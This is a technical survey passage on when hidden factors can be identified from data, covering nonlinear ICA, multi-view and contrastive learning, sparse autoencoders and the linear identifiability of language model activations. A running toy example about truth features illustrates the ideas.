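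*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning into one framework. An observed attribute, such as an environment, selects a distribution over hidden concepts, and a fixed mixing function turns the concepts into observations. The attribute potential is the log-ratio log p(c|a) − log p(c|a₀), which compares the probability of concepts c under attributes a and a₀. Under some technical conditions, if two models give the same distribution of observations at every observed attribute, then a single one-to-one map between their concepts turns all the potentials of one model into those of the other.

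This extends the theorem of Squires and Ravikumar from one distribution to many, and each new attribute can only reduce the number of ambiguities. Yi and colleagues still rely on the separate arguments of the earlier papers to show that only reordering and rescaling remain. They also require that concepts possible at one attribute are possible at all of them, so a data set with only true statements would not qualify.

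The potentials also show when two models that agree on the observed attributes will agree on new ones. In the toy example with independent factors, (t, o) and (t, to) both fit the data sets with 50 and 80 per cent true statements, as long as Alice agrees with half of the statements in each. They make different predictions for a third data set, in which 80 per cent of statements are true and the second factor is +1 in 70 per cent of cases. False statements that Alice accepts make up 14 per cent of this data set if the second factor is her opinion, and 6 per cent if it is whether she is right.

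## From 2019: several views of the same factors

An auxiliary variable, such as a time stamp or the name of a data set, has to come with the data. Without one, a second observation of the same factors can sometimes take its place. For example, two instruments may record the same brain activity, or two photographs may show the same object. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* is named after the stone that bears one decree in three scripts, including Ancient Greek, which scholars could already read. The paper's problem is harder, like having only two texts, both in unknown languages.

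A second view doesn't help identify the factors if it only passes them through another mixing function. Suppose x = f(s) and x′ = f′(s), and let τ be one of the maps from the 1999 proof. The false factors τ(s) then explain both views as well as the true ones do, with f∘τ⁻¹ and f′∘τ⁻¹ as the mixing functions. Ruling out the false factors requires a change between the views that acts on the true factors separately.

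### Two views with noise

*The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* adds noise to one of the views:

x = f(s) and x′ = f′(s′), where s′ᵢ depends only on sᵢ and on its own independent noise.

The factors are independent, and f and f′ can be any smooth, invertible functions. As in the methods with an auxiliary variable, a classifier learns to tell real pairs (x, x′) from shuffled ones. The Jacobian cancels again, and the log-ratio becomes

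log p(x, x′) − log p(x) − log p(x′) = Σᵢ [log p(s′ᵢ|sᵢ) − log p(s′ᵢ)].

The second view therefore takes the place of u. Because the noise acts on each factor separately, the factors are independent given x′, whereas independence given u was an assumption in the earlier proofs. If the second view is the next time point of a series, the setting includes that of permutation-contrastive learning.

The clean view then determines the factors up to order and a separate transformation of each, provided the views are "sufficiently distinct". For D factors, this means that at every s there are 2D values of s′ at which the first and second derivatives of log p(s′ᵢ|sᵢ) with respect to sᵢ form linearly independent vectors. The condition resembles the Assumption of Variability, with values of s′ instead of u.

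Additive Gaussian noise violates the theorem's linear-independence condition. The second derivative of the noise's log-density is constant, so with two factors, two of the four entries in each vector never change. At most three such vectors can be linearly independent, and the theorem requires four. If the factors are also Gaussian and have equal noise, they cannot be identified, because factors and noise can rotate together without changing the distribution of the data. With suitable non-Gaussian noise, even Gaussian factors are identifiable.

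The toy example shows how noise in a second view helps identify the factors. With unrestricted mixing, the pairs (t, o), (t, t·o) and (o, t·o) all fit a single view. Suppose the second view contains noisy copies of t and o, each flipped independently in 10 per cent of pairs. Whenever t alone flips, t·o flips too, so the noise does not act on t and t·o independently. The table gives the covariance between the changes in the two factors, counting a change as −1 if the factor flips and +1 if it stays the same. A pair of factors fits only if this covariance is zero.

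| Second view | (t, o) | (t, t·o) | (o, t·o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors stay the same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each flips in 10% of pairs | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| t stays the same, o takes a fresh value | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Noise in both factors leaves only the true pair, up to order and sign. No noise leaves all three.

If both views are noisy, the theorem recovers the noisy factors of each view and matches them across views. It recovers s itself only in the limit where the noise in one view disappears. A researcher can't remove the noise by simply averaging the factors recovered from many views, because the method recovers each view's factors through a different unknown distortion. For additive noise with bounded variance, infinitely many views still determine s up to scale and shift if certain conditions hold, including one on the unobserved noise. The paper has proofs but no experiments, so it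 doesn't show how well the classifier would work on finite data.

### Pairs that share a factor exactly

Sometimes a factor stays exactly the same between views. For example, two successive video frames may show the same object in a different place. If such a factor is continuous, almost no shuffled pair shares its value exactly, so the log-ratio is infinite for every real pair and therefore useless. A more direct approach is to look for functions that give the same output on both views.

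Suppose that two activations come from different statements with the same truth value, and that Alice's opinions of the two statements are independent. A balanced yes/no function returns "yes" for half of the data. The four points of the toy example allow six such functions, which are t, o, t·o and their negations. Only t and −t always return the same value for both activations, because they don't depend on Alice's opinion. The other four return the same value for only half of the pairs. The function has to be balanced because a function that always returns "yes" would also return the same value for every pair.

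This result doesn't require linear mixing. Unlike linear ICA, it also lets a researcher identify what the recovered factor represents. If the researcher knows that the paired statements share only their truth value, then the recovered factor is truth, up to its sign.

Adding a third fair coin c, which is +1 if most people believe the statement, gives eight points and 70 balanced functions. If each pair shares c as well as t, six of these functions always agree: t, c, t·c and their negations. The function t·c is +1 when most people are right about the statement. Requiring agreement excludes Alice's opinion but can't separate truth from common belief, so it identifies t and c only as a block. Paraphrases of one statement would have this problem, since they share common belief as well as truth. With four shared coins, 12,870 functions always agree.

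Pairs that share different factors can break up the block. If some pairs share t and c while others share t and o, only t and −t match within every pair. The researcher doesn't need to know which factors each pair shares.

Factors can also be separable when none of them is the same in every pair. Suppose that in each pair one of the three coins, chosen at random, is flipped again. Then t, o and c each agree in five sixths of the pairs, a product of two of them in two thirds, and the product of all three in half. Of the 70 balanced functions, only t, o, c and their negations agree in five sixths of the pairs. This separates the three factors, but they have identical roles, so the pairs no longer show which one is truth.

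### Learning from pairs without knowing what changed

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, developed a theory of when weak supervision guarantees disentanglement. The theory covers labels for some of the factors, pairs of images that match in a factor, and pairs of images ranked by a factor. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, showed that a researcher using matching pairs doesn't need to know which factors match.

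In their model, the same smooth, invertible mixing function generates both images in a pair from independent, continuous factors. A random set of factors keeps its values from one image to the other, and the other k factors take new ones. The researcher knows k but not which factors changed. The factors are identifiable up to order and a separate transformation of each if, for every factor, some two pairs of images have that factor as the only one unchanged in both pairs.

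The proof first considers pairs that all share the same set of factors. Because the factors are continuous, a factor that changes almost never takes the same value again, so in a correct model the number of coordinates that match across a pair equals the number of shared factors. The matching coordinates can depend only on the shared factors, and the others only on the changed factors. This separates the two groups of factors, but the factors within each group may still be entangled. When the shared set varies between pairs, the factors are divided in different ways, and if two shared sets have only one factor in common, that factor must have its own coordinate.

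Taken literally, the overlap condition rules out pairs in which only one of four or more factors changes. With four factors, for example, any two sets of three overlap in at least two. But the block argument covers this case by itself, because a factor that changes alone is a block of one.

The algorithm, Ada-GVAE, adds three steps to the beta-VAE:

1. For each latent coordinate, the algorithm computes the KL divergence between the encoder's distributions for the two images.
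2. It treats a coordinate as shared if its divergence is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest divergence.
3. It replaces the two distributions of each shared coordinate with their average, and trains the decoder to reproduce both images.

For divergences of 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0, the midpoint is 1.55, so the algorithm would average the first two coordinates and keep the third separate. The rule estimates k separately for each pair. It always gets k right if the encoder is already disentangled, but no proof covers the earlier stages of training.

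Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs of images from five data sets, including photographs of a real robot arm, and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised models. The models trained on pairs were consistently better disentangled. Setting β to 1, as in an ordinary VAE, usually worked best. The method performed better when fewer factors changed within a pair. A version that relied on annotations of which factor had changed did worse when the annotations were incomplete.

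The pairs also helped with choosing a good run, which the unsupervised methods had failed to do in 2019. Locatello and colleagues selected models without labels, by how well each model reconstructed the pairs. The selected models were competitive even with unsupervised models chosen with full access to the true factors.

The researchers made the pairs themselves by changing known factors and looking up the matching images. The experiment shows that the method works on pairs with the assumed structure, even though the factors in these data sets are discrete and the theorem requires continuous ones. It does not show how often natural pairs have this structure.

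### Contrastive learning as inversion

Contrastive learning is a popular way to train image models without labels. An encoder learns to give similar representations to related images (positive pairs), such as two edited versions of one photograph, and different representations to unrelated images. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved that contrastive learning can undo the mixing even if every factor changes a little between views.

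They assume that the vector of factors z is uniformly distributed on a sphere, and that its partner z̃ has a density proportional to exp(κ zᵀz̃), where κ controls how close the partners are. The mixing is one-to-one but otherwise unknown. Let h(z) be the representation that the encoder produces for the image with factors z. The proof has three steps:

1. With infinitely many unrelated images, the training loss becomes a cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and the one implied by the encoder, which is proportional to exp(h(z)ᵀh(z̃)/τ), where τ is a fixed setting.
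2. The loss is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so h(z)ᵀh(z̃) is proportional to zᵀz̃ for every pair of points.
3. A map of the sphere that preserves these products up to a constant is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection and a change of scale.

The encoder has therefore removed the nonlinearity but may still mix truth and opinion through a rotation. The axes can be found only if the distribution of partners treats them differently from other directions. Zimmermann and colleagues show this for factors that are uniform on a convex region such as a box, with a density of partners proportional to exp(−δ(z, z̃)), where δ measures distance. If δ is the sum of the absolute changes in each factor, the factors are recovered up to order, sign and scale. The same holds for a family of similar distances, but not for ordinary Euclidean distance.

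A step from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and a step from (0, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) both have a Euclidean length of 1, but their absolute changes add up to 1 and 1.41. If steps become less likely as the sum of absolute changes grows, a step along one axis is more likely than an equally long diagonal step. If likelihood depends only on Euclidean length, both steps are equally likely and can't be used to identify the axes, as with Gaussian sources in linear ICA.

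On artificial data with ten factors that met the assumptions for the sphere, the encoder recovered a linear map of the factors almost perfectly. A linear regression explained 99.4 per cent of the factors' variance, compared with 99.7 per cent for a model trained on the true factors. The researchers then rendered 250,000 images of a coloured object under a spotlight, also with ten factors, this time uniform on a box. The table shows how much variance a linear map explains and how strongly individual coordinates correlate with individual factors.

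| Positive pairs | Shape of the representation | Linear map | Individual factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian changes to the factors | box | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Gaussian changes to the factors | unbounded | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Gaussian changes to the factors | sphere | 65.7% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary image edits | sphere | 45.5% | 46.3% |

The first two rows differ mainly in whether the encoder finds the axes. Gaussian changes don't reveal them, but the sides of a box do, because rotating the box would change its shape. The last row is closest to how engineers train image models, and in it the encoder recovers less than half of the variance. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute the drop from the third row to a mismatch between the changes caused by image edits and those the loss assumes. Their claim that the method tolerates severe violations of the assumptions holds for most of their artificial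 data but not for this case.

They also tested the method on outlines of pedestrians from real videos, using frames 0.05 seconds apart on average. A loss based on absolute changes recovered individual factors with an average correlation of 77.1 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for one based on Gaussian changes. This result fits earlier evidence that only a few factors change much between nearby frames.

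### What augmentations leave unchanged

Augmentations are edits to training images, such as cropping and recolouring. Recolouring can change an object's colour completely while leaving its shape alone, so augmentations don't fit Zimmermann and colleagues' assumption that every factor moves a little. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) therefore divides the factors into content, which the augmentation leaves unchanged, and style, which it may change. Representations that agree across the two views, while keeping as much information as possible, recover the content as a block, up to an invertible function.

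In the toy example with three coins, t and c are the content and o is the style. The information requirement serves the same purpose as requiring balanced functions. Without it, the encoder could give every image the same representation.

The argument still works if content and style are dependent. Suppose that Alice agrees with 90 per cent of true statements and 10 per cent of false ones, and that the paired statements again share only their truth value. Her opinions of the two statements match in 82 per cent of pairs, because both depend on the truth value. But t matches in every pair, so t and −t are still the only balanced functions that always match. Most of the theorems with an auxiliary variable do not apply in this case. The difference between 82 and 100 per cent may be hard to detect if the activations are noisy.

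The isolation of content may also help explain the weak result with ordinary image edits. An encoder that learns to ignore whatever the edits change would lose the colours of the object and the spotlight, which are among the ten factors, so the low score may partly reflect successful removal of style.

The choice of augmentation takes the place of labels. Recolouring images treats colour as style, and the data can't show whether that is right. An augmentation of text that changed the truth of some statements as well as their style would remove both from the learned representation.

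### Views that contain only some of the factors

So far, both views have contained every factor, though some factors changed value between them. In 2024, Yao and others studied views that each contain only some of the factors, as a photograph and its caption might. Each view may have its own mixing function.

Suppose three language models read the same statement. The first model's activation contains t and o, the second's t and c, and the third's o and c. If a yes/no function of the first activation always agrees with a yes/no function of the second, neither function can depend on o or c. The shared factor is therefore t, up to its sign. Comparing the first and third models in the same way recovers o, and comparing the second and third recovers c.

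Without the third model, the other two still determine t, but not the rest of the first activation. The pairs (t, o) and (t, t·o) both fit, because the second activation doesn't depend on o. If the second model also contained o, agreement between the first two would recover t and o only as a block. Adding a view can therefore help only if it overlaps with the others in a new way.

### Comparing classes

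Many data sets have classes, such as species of animal, but no pairs. A class is an auxiliary variable, but Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, use it much like a set of partial views. Each class influences only some of the concepts, and the pattern of these links determines which concepts are identifiable.

In their example, the class "shark" is linked to the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while "turtle" is linked to "ocean" and "shell". Their first theorem states that, for any two classes, the concepts linked to only one class can be separated from all the concepts of the other. Comparing sharks with turtles therefore separates "shell" from the three shark concepts. It also separates "predator" and "sleek body" from "ocean" and "shell", but not from each other. A third class linked to only one of these two could separate them.

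The mixing can be any smooth, invertible function, and the concepts must be independent given the class. Zheng and colleagues make no assumption about the shape of the concepts' distributions. They require that the effects of the classes vary enough across the data, and that the fitted model has no more links between classes and concepts than the true one.

The theorem for two classes also applies if only some concepts meet the conditions. In the toy example, suppose one class of statements is linked to t and c, and another to c and o. The theorem then guarantees a coordinate that follows t alone and another that follows o alone. It guarantees no such coordinate for c, because both classes are linked to c.

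A second theorem shows that if the classes are diverse enough, all the concepts that depend on the class are identifiable up to order and a separate transformation of each. Zheng and colleagues also show how to recover the links and report supporting results on artificial data and five real data sets.

Their theorems rely on sparse links between classes and concepts. If every class were linked to every concept, comparing classes could not separate the concepts. Sparse shift autoencoders apply a related idea to language models, using pairs of texts that differ in only a few concepts.

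## From 2021: restricted mixing and sparse factors

If a researcher has only a single collection of activations, with no auxiliary variable or second view, any further assumptions must concern the mixing function or the factors themselves. One option is to restrict the mixing function, since the impossibility proofs of 1999 and 2019 allowed any smooth function. The other is to assume that only a few of many possible factors are active at once, as researchers do when they use sparse autoencoders on language models.

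### Independent mechanism analysis

Gresele and colleagues motivate independent mechanism analysis (IMA) with a party where microphones record several people talking. Each speaker's position determines how that voice reaches the microphones, and speakers do not normally coordinate their positions. IMA formalizes this lack of coordination by requiring the columns of the mixing function's Jacobian to be perpendicular at every point. Column i describes how the observations respond to a small change in factor i.

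A contrast measures how far a mixing function f violates the condition:

Σᵢ log ‖∂f/∂sᵢ‖ − log |det J|.

The first term is the log-volume of a rectangular box whose sides are as long as the columns. The second is the log-volume of the slanted box that the columns span. The contrast is zero if the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise. Reordering the factors or transforming each one separately does not change it.

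Gresele and colleagues prove that if the true mixing satisfies the condition and at least two observations are dependent, every solution from the Darmois construction has a positive average contrast, so a researcher can reject it. A second theorem rules out a rotation of the kind Locatello and colleagues used in 2019 if the mixing is conformal and the rotation moves the axis of at least one non-Gaussian factor off the coordinate axes.

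These theorems cover only two families of false solutions, and perpendicular columns alone are not enough to identify the factors. If x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians, the factors could be x₁ and x₂, or they could be the distance from the origin and the direction, which are also independent and, as in the example of the ball on a field, have perpendicular effects. Both pairs of factors have a contrast of zero.

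In simulations with two factors and 1,000 random mixing functions that satisfied the condition, every learned Darmois solution had a clearly positive contrast. Penalising the contrast while fitting a flexible model also improved recovery when there were five or seven factors.

If the true mixing violates the condition, false factors can have a lower contrast than the true ones. In the earlier example with x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₁ + s₂, the columns are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the contrast is log √2, or about 0.35. The false factors that the Darmois construction finds when it starts from x₂ have an average contrast of 0.13. In simulations by Gresele and colleagues with neural networks as the mixing functions, the Darmois solutions typically still had a higher contrast than the true factors, so this failure may be uncommon.

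For activations, the condition requires truth and Alice's opinion to have perpendicular effects. Gresele and colleagues point out that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 entries, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 0.016. But a model's directions may not be random, and at most 4,096 directions can be mutually perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions, so the condition fails if the activation carries more factors than entries. A researcher needs labels for both factors to measure the angle between them directly.

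### Structural sparsity

Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, restrict which observations each factor affects. For every factor, there must be a set of observations that have only that factor in common. Suppose an activation has three entries. The first depends on truth and Alice's opinion, the second on truth and common belief, and the third on Alice's opinion and common belief. The first two entries share only truth, the first and third share only Alice's opinion, and the second and third share only common belief. This is like the example with three language models, but with entries of one activation in place of views.

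The researcher does not need to know the pattern of zeros in advance. Among all models that fit the data, the method chooses one whose Jacobian has the fewest entries that are ever non-zero, because mixing the factors usually makes some zero entries non-zero. Under the theorem's assumptions, independent factors are then identifiable up to order and a separate transformation of each. Minimizing the number of non-zero entries can also identify Gaussian sources in linear ICA, since rotating them makes the mixing matrix denser.

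But counting zeros is not always enough. In the example, the true Jacobian has six non-zero entries out of nine, and the Darmois construction gives a triangular Jacobian, which also has at most six. The theorem excludes this solution with a further assumption, which in effect rules out zeros that arise from several terms cancelling exactly. Zheng and colleagues argue that this assumption almost always holds given enough data, but nobody can check it directly because it involves the true mixing. The tie matters less with more factors. With 100 factors and two per observation, the true Jacobian has 200 non-zero entries, while a triangular one can have up to 5,050.

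The toy activation violates structural sparsity because both of its entries depend on both t and o. With two factors and two entries, the condition allows no mixing. Real activations probably violate it too, since individual neurons often respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) criticises the 2022 theorem for requiring the condition to hold for all factors. A single factor that affects every entry breaks it, because every set of entries then has that factor in common.

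### Dictionary learning

Dictionary learning assumes that x = Dz, where D is a matrix with more columns than rows and z, the code, has at most k non-zero entries. The columns of D are called atoms. Each factor can affect any number of entries of x. Overcomplete linear ICA uses the same equation but assumes that the factors are independent instead of sparse.

Sparsity helps because it confines the data to a few flat regions. Suppose that exactly two factors are active in every text. Activations from texts where truth and Alice's opinion are active lie in one plane, and those from texts where truth and common belief are active lie in another. If the planes are distinct, they meet in a line, which is the direction of truth. Given enough combinations of active factors, we could find every atom this way.

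Hillar and Sommer proved a uniqueness theorem of this kind in 2015, between related results from 2006 and 2019. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, summarise this work as showing that, if the codes are rich enough, only one dictionary of a given size and sparsity fits the data. They formalise two requirements:

- Different sparse codes must produce different activations. Any 2k atoms must therefore be linearly independent, since otherwise two codes with k active atoms each could give the same activation.
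- Every combination of k atoms must occur, with strengths so varied that the codes do not fall into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces.

The toy example fails the second requirement. Its four activations lie on the x₁ and x₂ axes. A dictionary with one atom along each axis needs only one active atom per activation, while a dictionary of t and o needs two. The sparsest description therefore uses the entangled coordinates x₁ and x₂.

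If t and o varied in strength, the activations would fill the plane and this shortcut would disappear. But any two directions in the plane could then serve as atoms. Identifying the direction of truth would also require texts in which truth is active without Alice's opinion, such as statements on which she has no view.

### Sparse autoencoders and random seeds

Classical dictionary-learning algorithms do not scale to the billions of tokens that researchers use for language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces them with a small neural network:

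z = σ(W(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b′,

where W is the encoder matrix, D is the dictionary, b and b′ are offsets, and σ sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is called a latent. A common objective minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the second term penalises the sum of the latents' absolute values. A TopK SAE needs no such penalty because it keeps only the k largest entries. The atoms have length 1, since otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging D. Ordinary SAEs train on single activations, not on pairs as sparse shift autoencoders do.

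Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether two training runs learn the same dictionary. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on activations from Pythia 160M, a small language model. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximise the average similarity of the pairs. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

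Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. The figure was 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in a given SAE appeared in none of the others. The proportion of shared latents was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Many of the unshared latents had clear interpretations, so a single run probably misses some meaningful features.

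An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), found that training was robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs, which set negative values to zero and rely on the penalty for sparsity. In their own experiments, SAEs trained with the penalty also agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

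These results show that training is unstable, but they don't show that the best dictionary is ambiguous. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training objective, and different runs may stop at different optima even if a single dictionary fits best.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that latents recurring across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns. In a synthetic model, runs with different seeds recovered the same low-dimensional subspaces but divided them into different latents. This is block identification, which would not separate truth from Alice's opinion if the two shared such a subspace.

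### Conditions for agreement between runs

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE nearly identifiable if any two training runs give approximately the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign. Two runs can learn the same atoms but give different codes. Suppose a dictionary contains the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The point (3, 3) is three times the first plus three times the second, and also √5 times the third plus √5 times the fourth. Both codes have two active atoms and reconstruct the point exactly.

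Their theorem therefore has conditions on the atoms, the codes and the reconstruction. Both SAEs must meet them:

| Condition | Requirement | Can a researcher check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly perpendicular atoms | The atoms active in any two texts are together close to perpendicular, with deviation δ | Yes, from the trained dictionary, on a sample of texts |
| Varied combinations | For each latent, two texts share only that latent, and for any two latents, each occurs in one of two texts with nothing in common | Partly, by counting which latents occur together |
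| Low error | The reconstruction error on every text is below a threshold | The error is easy to measure, but the threshold is not |
| Varied strengths | For each set of active latents, the strengths cover a region of positive volume | Hardly, because the same 40 latents may never be active together twice |

The theorem also assumes that activations are bounded in length and that each code is the best fit for its set of active latents. Under these conditions, matching atoms differ by at most 2(1 + 2/α)η, where

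η = 2√k·ε/(ζ√(1 − δ)) and α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²).

Here ε is the largest reconstruction error and ζ measures how varied the strengths are. The matched codes differ by at most

2ε/√(1 − δ) + 2√k(1 + 2/α)η(B + ε)/(1 − δ),

where B is the largest length of an activation. Both bounds go to zero as ε does.

For realistic errors, the theorem gives little assurance. With activations of length 1, 40 active latents, δ = 0.1, ζ = 0.5 and an error of 0.002, matching atoms have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. But the bound on the difference between codes is about 2.3, which is uninformative because two codes of the permitted length can't differ by more than about 2.1. The condition on ε also never permits an error above about 0.007 with 40 active latents and activations of length 1. The best SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a typical error of about 0.38, more than fifty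 times that limit.

Their experiments add three changes to a TopK SAE, one after another. The first allows latents to be negative. An ordinary SAE may need two opposite latents for a factor such as t, which is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The second penalises atoms that are far from perpendicular, and the third gives the encoder several steps. The table compares runs with different seeds. Similarity is the average cosine between matched atoms, and overlap is the share of active latents that two runs have in common.

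| SAE | Synthetic: similarity | Synthetic: overlap | Pythia: squared error | Pythia: similarity | Pythia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| + negative latents | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| + penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| + stronger encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On synthetic data, the full method recovers almost the same dictionary and codes every time, even though its typical error of about 0.03 is above the level the conditions permit. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. On Pythia, the full method has the lowest error but the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the obstacle, but acknowledge that the dictionary may be too small.

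After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues found an error in the proof while formalising it in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The original condition on varied strengths was too weak, so they replaced it with the one in the table. The new condition excludes factors like the coins t and o, whose strengths take only two values.

### Testing for atomic features

Peng and colleagues ask whether language models have true atoms. They assume that every activation is exactly Az, where A is a fixed dictionary and z is a sparse non-negative code. They also assume that any 2K atoms are far from linearly dependent, where K is the largest number of atoms active in one text.

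Their first theorem extends the classical uniqueness result to dictionaries of other sizes. If the codes are rich enough, no dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer active atoms per text, and a smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many active atoms for some text. Nobody could verify the richness condition, because it requires every combination of K atoms to occur, and with 131,072 atoms and K = 64 there are about 10²³⁸ combinations. Some combinations are also impossible, since a feature for dogs can't be active unless a feature for pets is.

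The second theorem has weaker assumptions about the data. It requires that no atom almost always accompanies another, and that the sparsity of the dictionary matches that of the true codes. The dictionary has m atoms, fewer than the true number, and its error must be within a constant factor of the best possible. It then approximately recovers every atom whose frequency is at least a constant times the total frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the theorem guarantees recovery of a number of atoms proportional to √m. For m = 131,072, √m is only about 362, but simulations recovered a much larger share of the atoms.

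Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. They trained the SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector.

1. Many features of a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones. About 70 per cent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
2. SAEs trained on different data should share features. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis.
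3. Large SAEs should recover both broad and narrow features. Recovery of known hierarchies, such as places within regions, was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

The third prediction conflicts with the common view that broad features split into narrower ones as SAEs grow. In some cases, a broad feature, such as "starts with the letter a", faded at intermediate sizes and returned at larger ones. Peng and colleagues attribute this to "molecules", learned directions that combine several atoms. A small SAE saves space by merging atoms that often occur together, and a larger one can separate them. If Alice were well informed, her opinion would usually match the truth, and a small SAE might merge the two.

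The results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose, who also found that the most frequent latents were the ones that recurred across seeds. But the constant C is unspecified, so the theory doesn't predict a particular share of matches, and a match rate of 70 per cent is weak evidence for it. SAEs of different sizes could also agree because they share biases. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the predictions on the activations inside a language model's layers, where researchers look for truth features.

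## From 2021: which features of a language model can be identified

Two language models that assign the same probabilities to the next token after every text might still represent different features in their activations, so a truth feature could exist in one model and be missing from the other. A separate question is whether a researcher can recover the concepts in a single model's activations without labels. This section starts with comparisons between models because they show which properties of the activations are determined by the model's behaviour.

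### Two models with the same predictions

A language model turns a text x into a last-layer activation f(x), a vector with M entries. It also has a learned vector g(y) for each possible next token y, and computes the probability of that token as

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, worked out how far these probabilities determine f. Let (f, g) and (f′, g′) be two models with the same probabilities. Dividing the probability of token a by that of token b removes the sum, and taking logarithms gives

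(g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).

This holds for every text and every pair of tokens. Choose M pairs, and make their differences the columns of two matrices, L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x). If both matrices are invertible,

f′(x) = A f(x), with A = (L L′⁻¹)ᵀ.

The matrix A does not depend on x, so it converts one model's activations into the other's for every text.

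The assumption that L and L′ are invertible is called the diversity condition. It requires at least M + 1 tokens whose vector differences span all M dimensions. Roeder and colleagues consider this mild, because vectors that start from random values are almost never linearly dependent. In the smallest GPT-2 model, M is 768 and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, far more than the minimum of 769.

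The cancellation resembles the one in methods with an auxiliary variable, where a log-ratio removes the unknown Jacobian. But this theorem compares one model with another, and does not show that either has found the factors behind the text.

Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through four GPT-2 models and measured how well a linear map could align each pair of models. As they expected, the last layers matched better than three earlier layers. This is only indirect evidence for the theorem, because the theorem requires models of equal size with identical predictions, and these four differ in both. The theorem also doesn't cover earlier layers, where many truth probes operate, because a network could rearrange an earlier layer in a nonlinear way and undo the change in the next layer without altering any prediction.

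### What the linear map preserves

Suppose the last activation has two entries and the vocabulary has three tokens, "yes", "no" and "Alice". After each statement, the log-odds of "yes" over "no" are 2t and those of "Alice" over "no" are 2o. In every two-entry model with these probabilities, the activation is an invertible linear map of (t, o). It could be (t, o), the toy activation ((t + o)/√2, (t − o)/√2), or (t + o, o).

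A linear probe can read truth from all three. If a probe with weights w reads truth from f, a probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw gives the same output on f′ = Af. So if truth is linearly readable in one model, it is linearly readable in every equivalent model, but the predictions give no reason to prefer one set of axes over another.

The angle between directions can also change. In the first two models, truth and Alice's opinion affect the activation in perpendicular directions. In the third, the directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Independent mechanism analysis assumes perpendicular directions, and we cannot justify that assumption from the model's predictions.

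This affects some common probes. One method subtracts the average activation of false statements from the average for true ones and scores each statement along that direction. In the first two models, the score is proportional to t. In the third, it is proportional to t + o, which is zero whenever Alice is wrong. A fitted probe that subtracts the second entry from the first would classify every statement in the third model correctly.

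Linear ICA, in contrast, recovers t and o up to order and sign in all three models, because A only changes the mixing matrix. But it requires the factors to be independent and non-Gaussian, which the theorem does not guarantee.

### Directions that the predictions do not use

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, drop both the diversity condition and the requirement that the models' activations have the same number of dimensions. Any part of an activation that is perpendicular to all the differences between token vectors has no effect on the probabilities, and neither does any part of a token vector that is perpendicular to every activation. They call the number of dimensions left after removing these parts the effective complexity.

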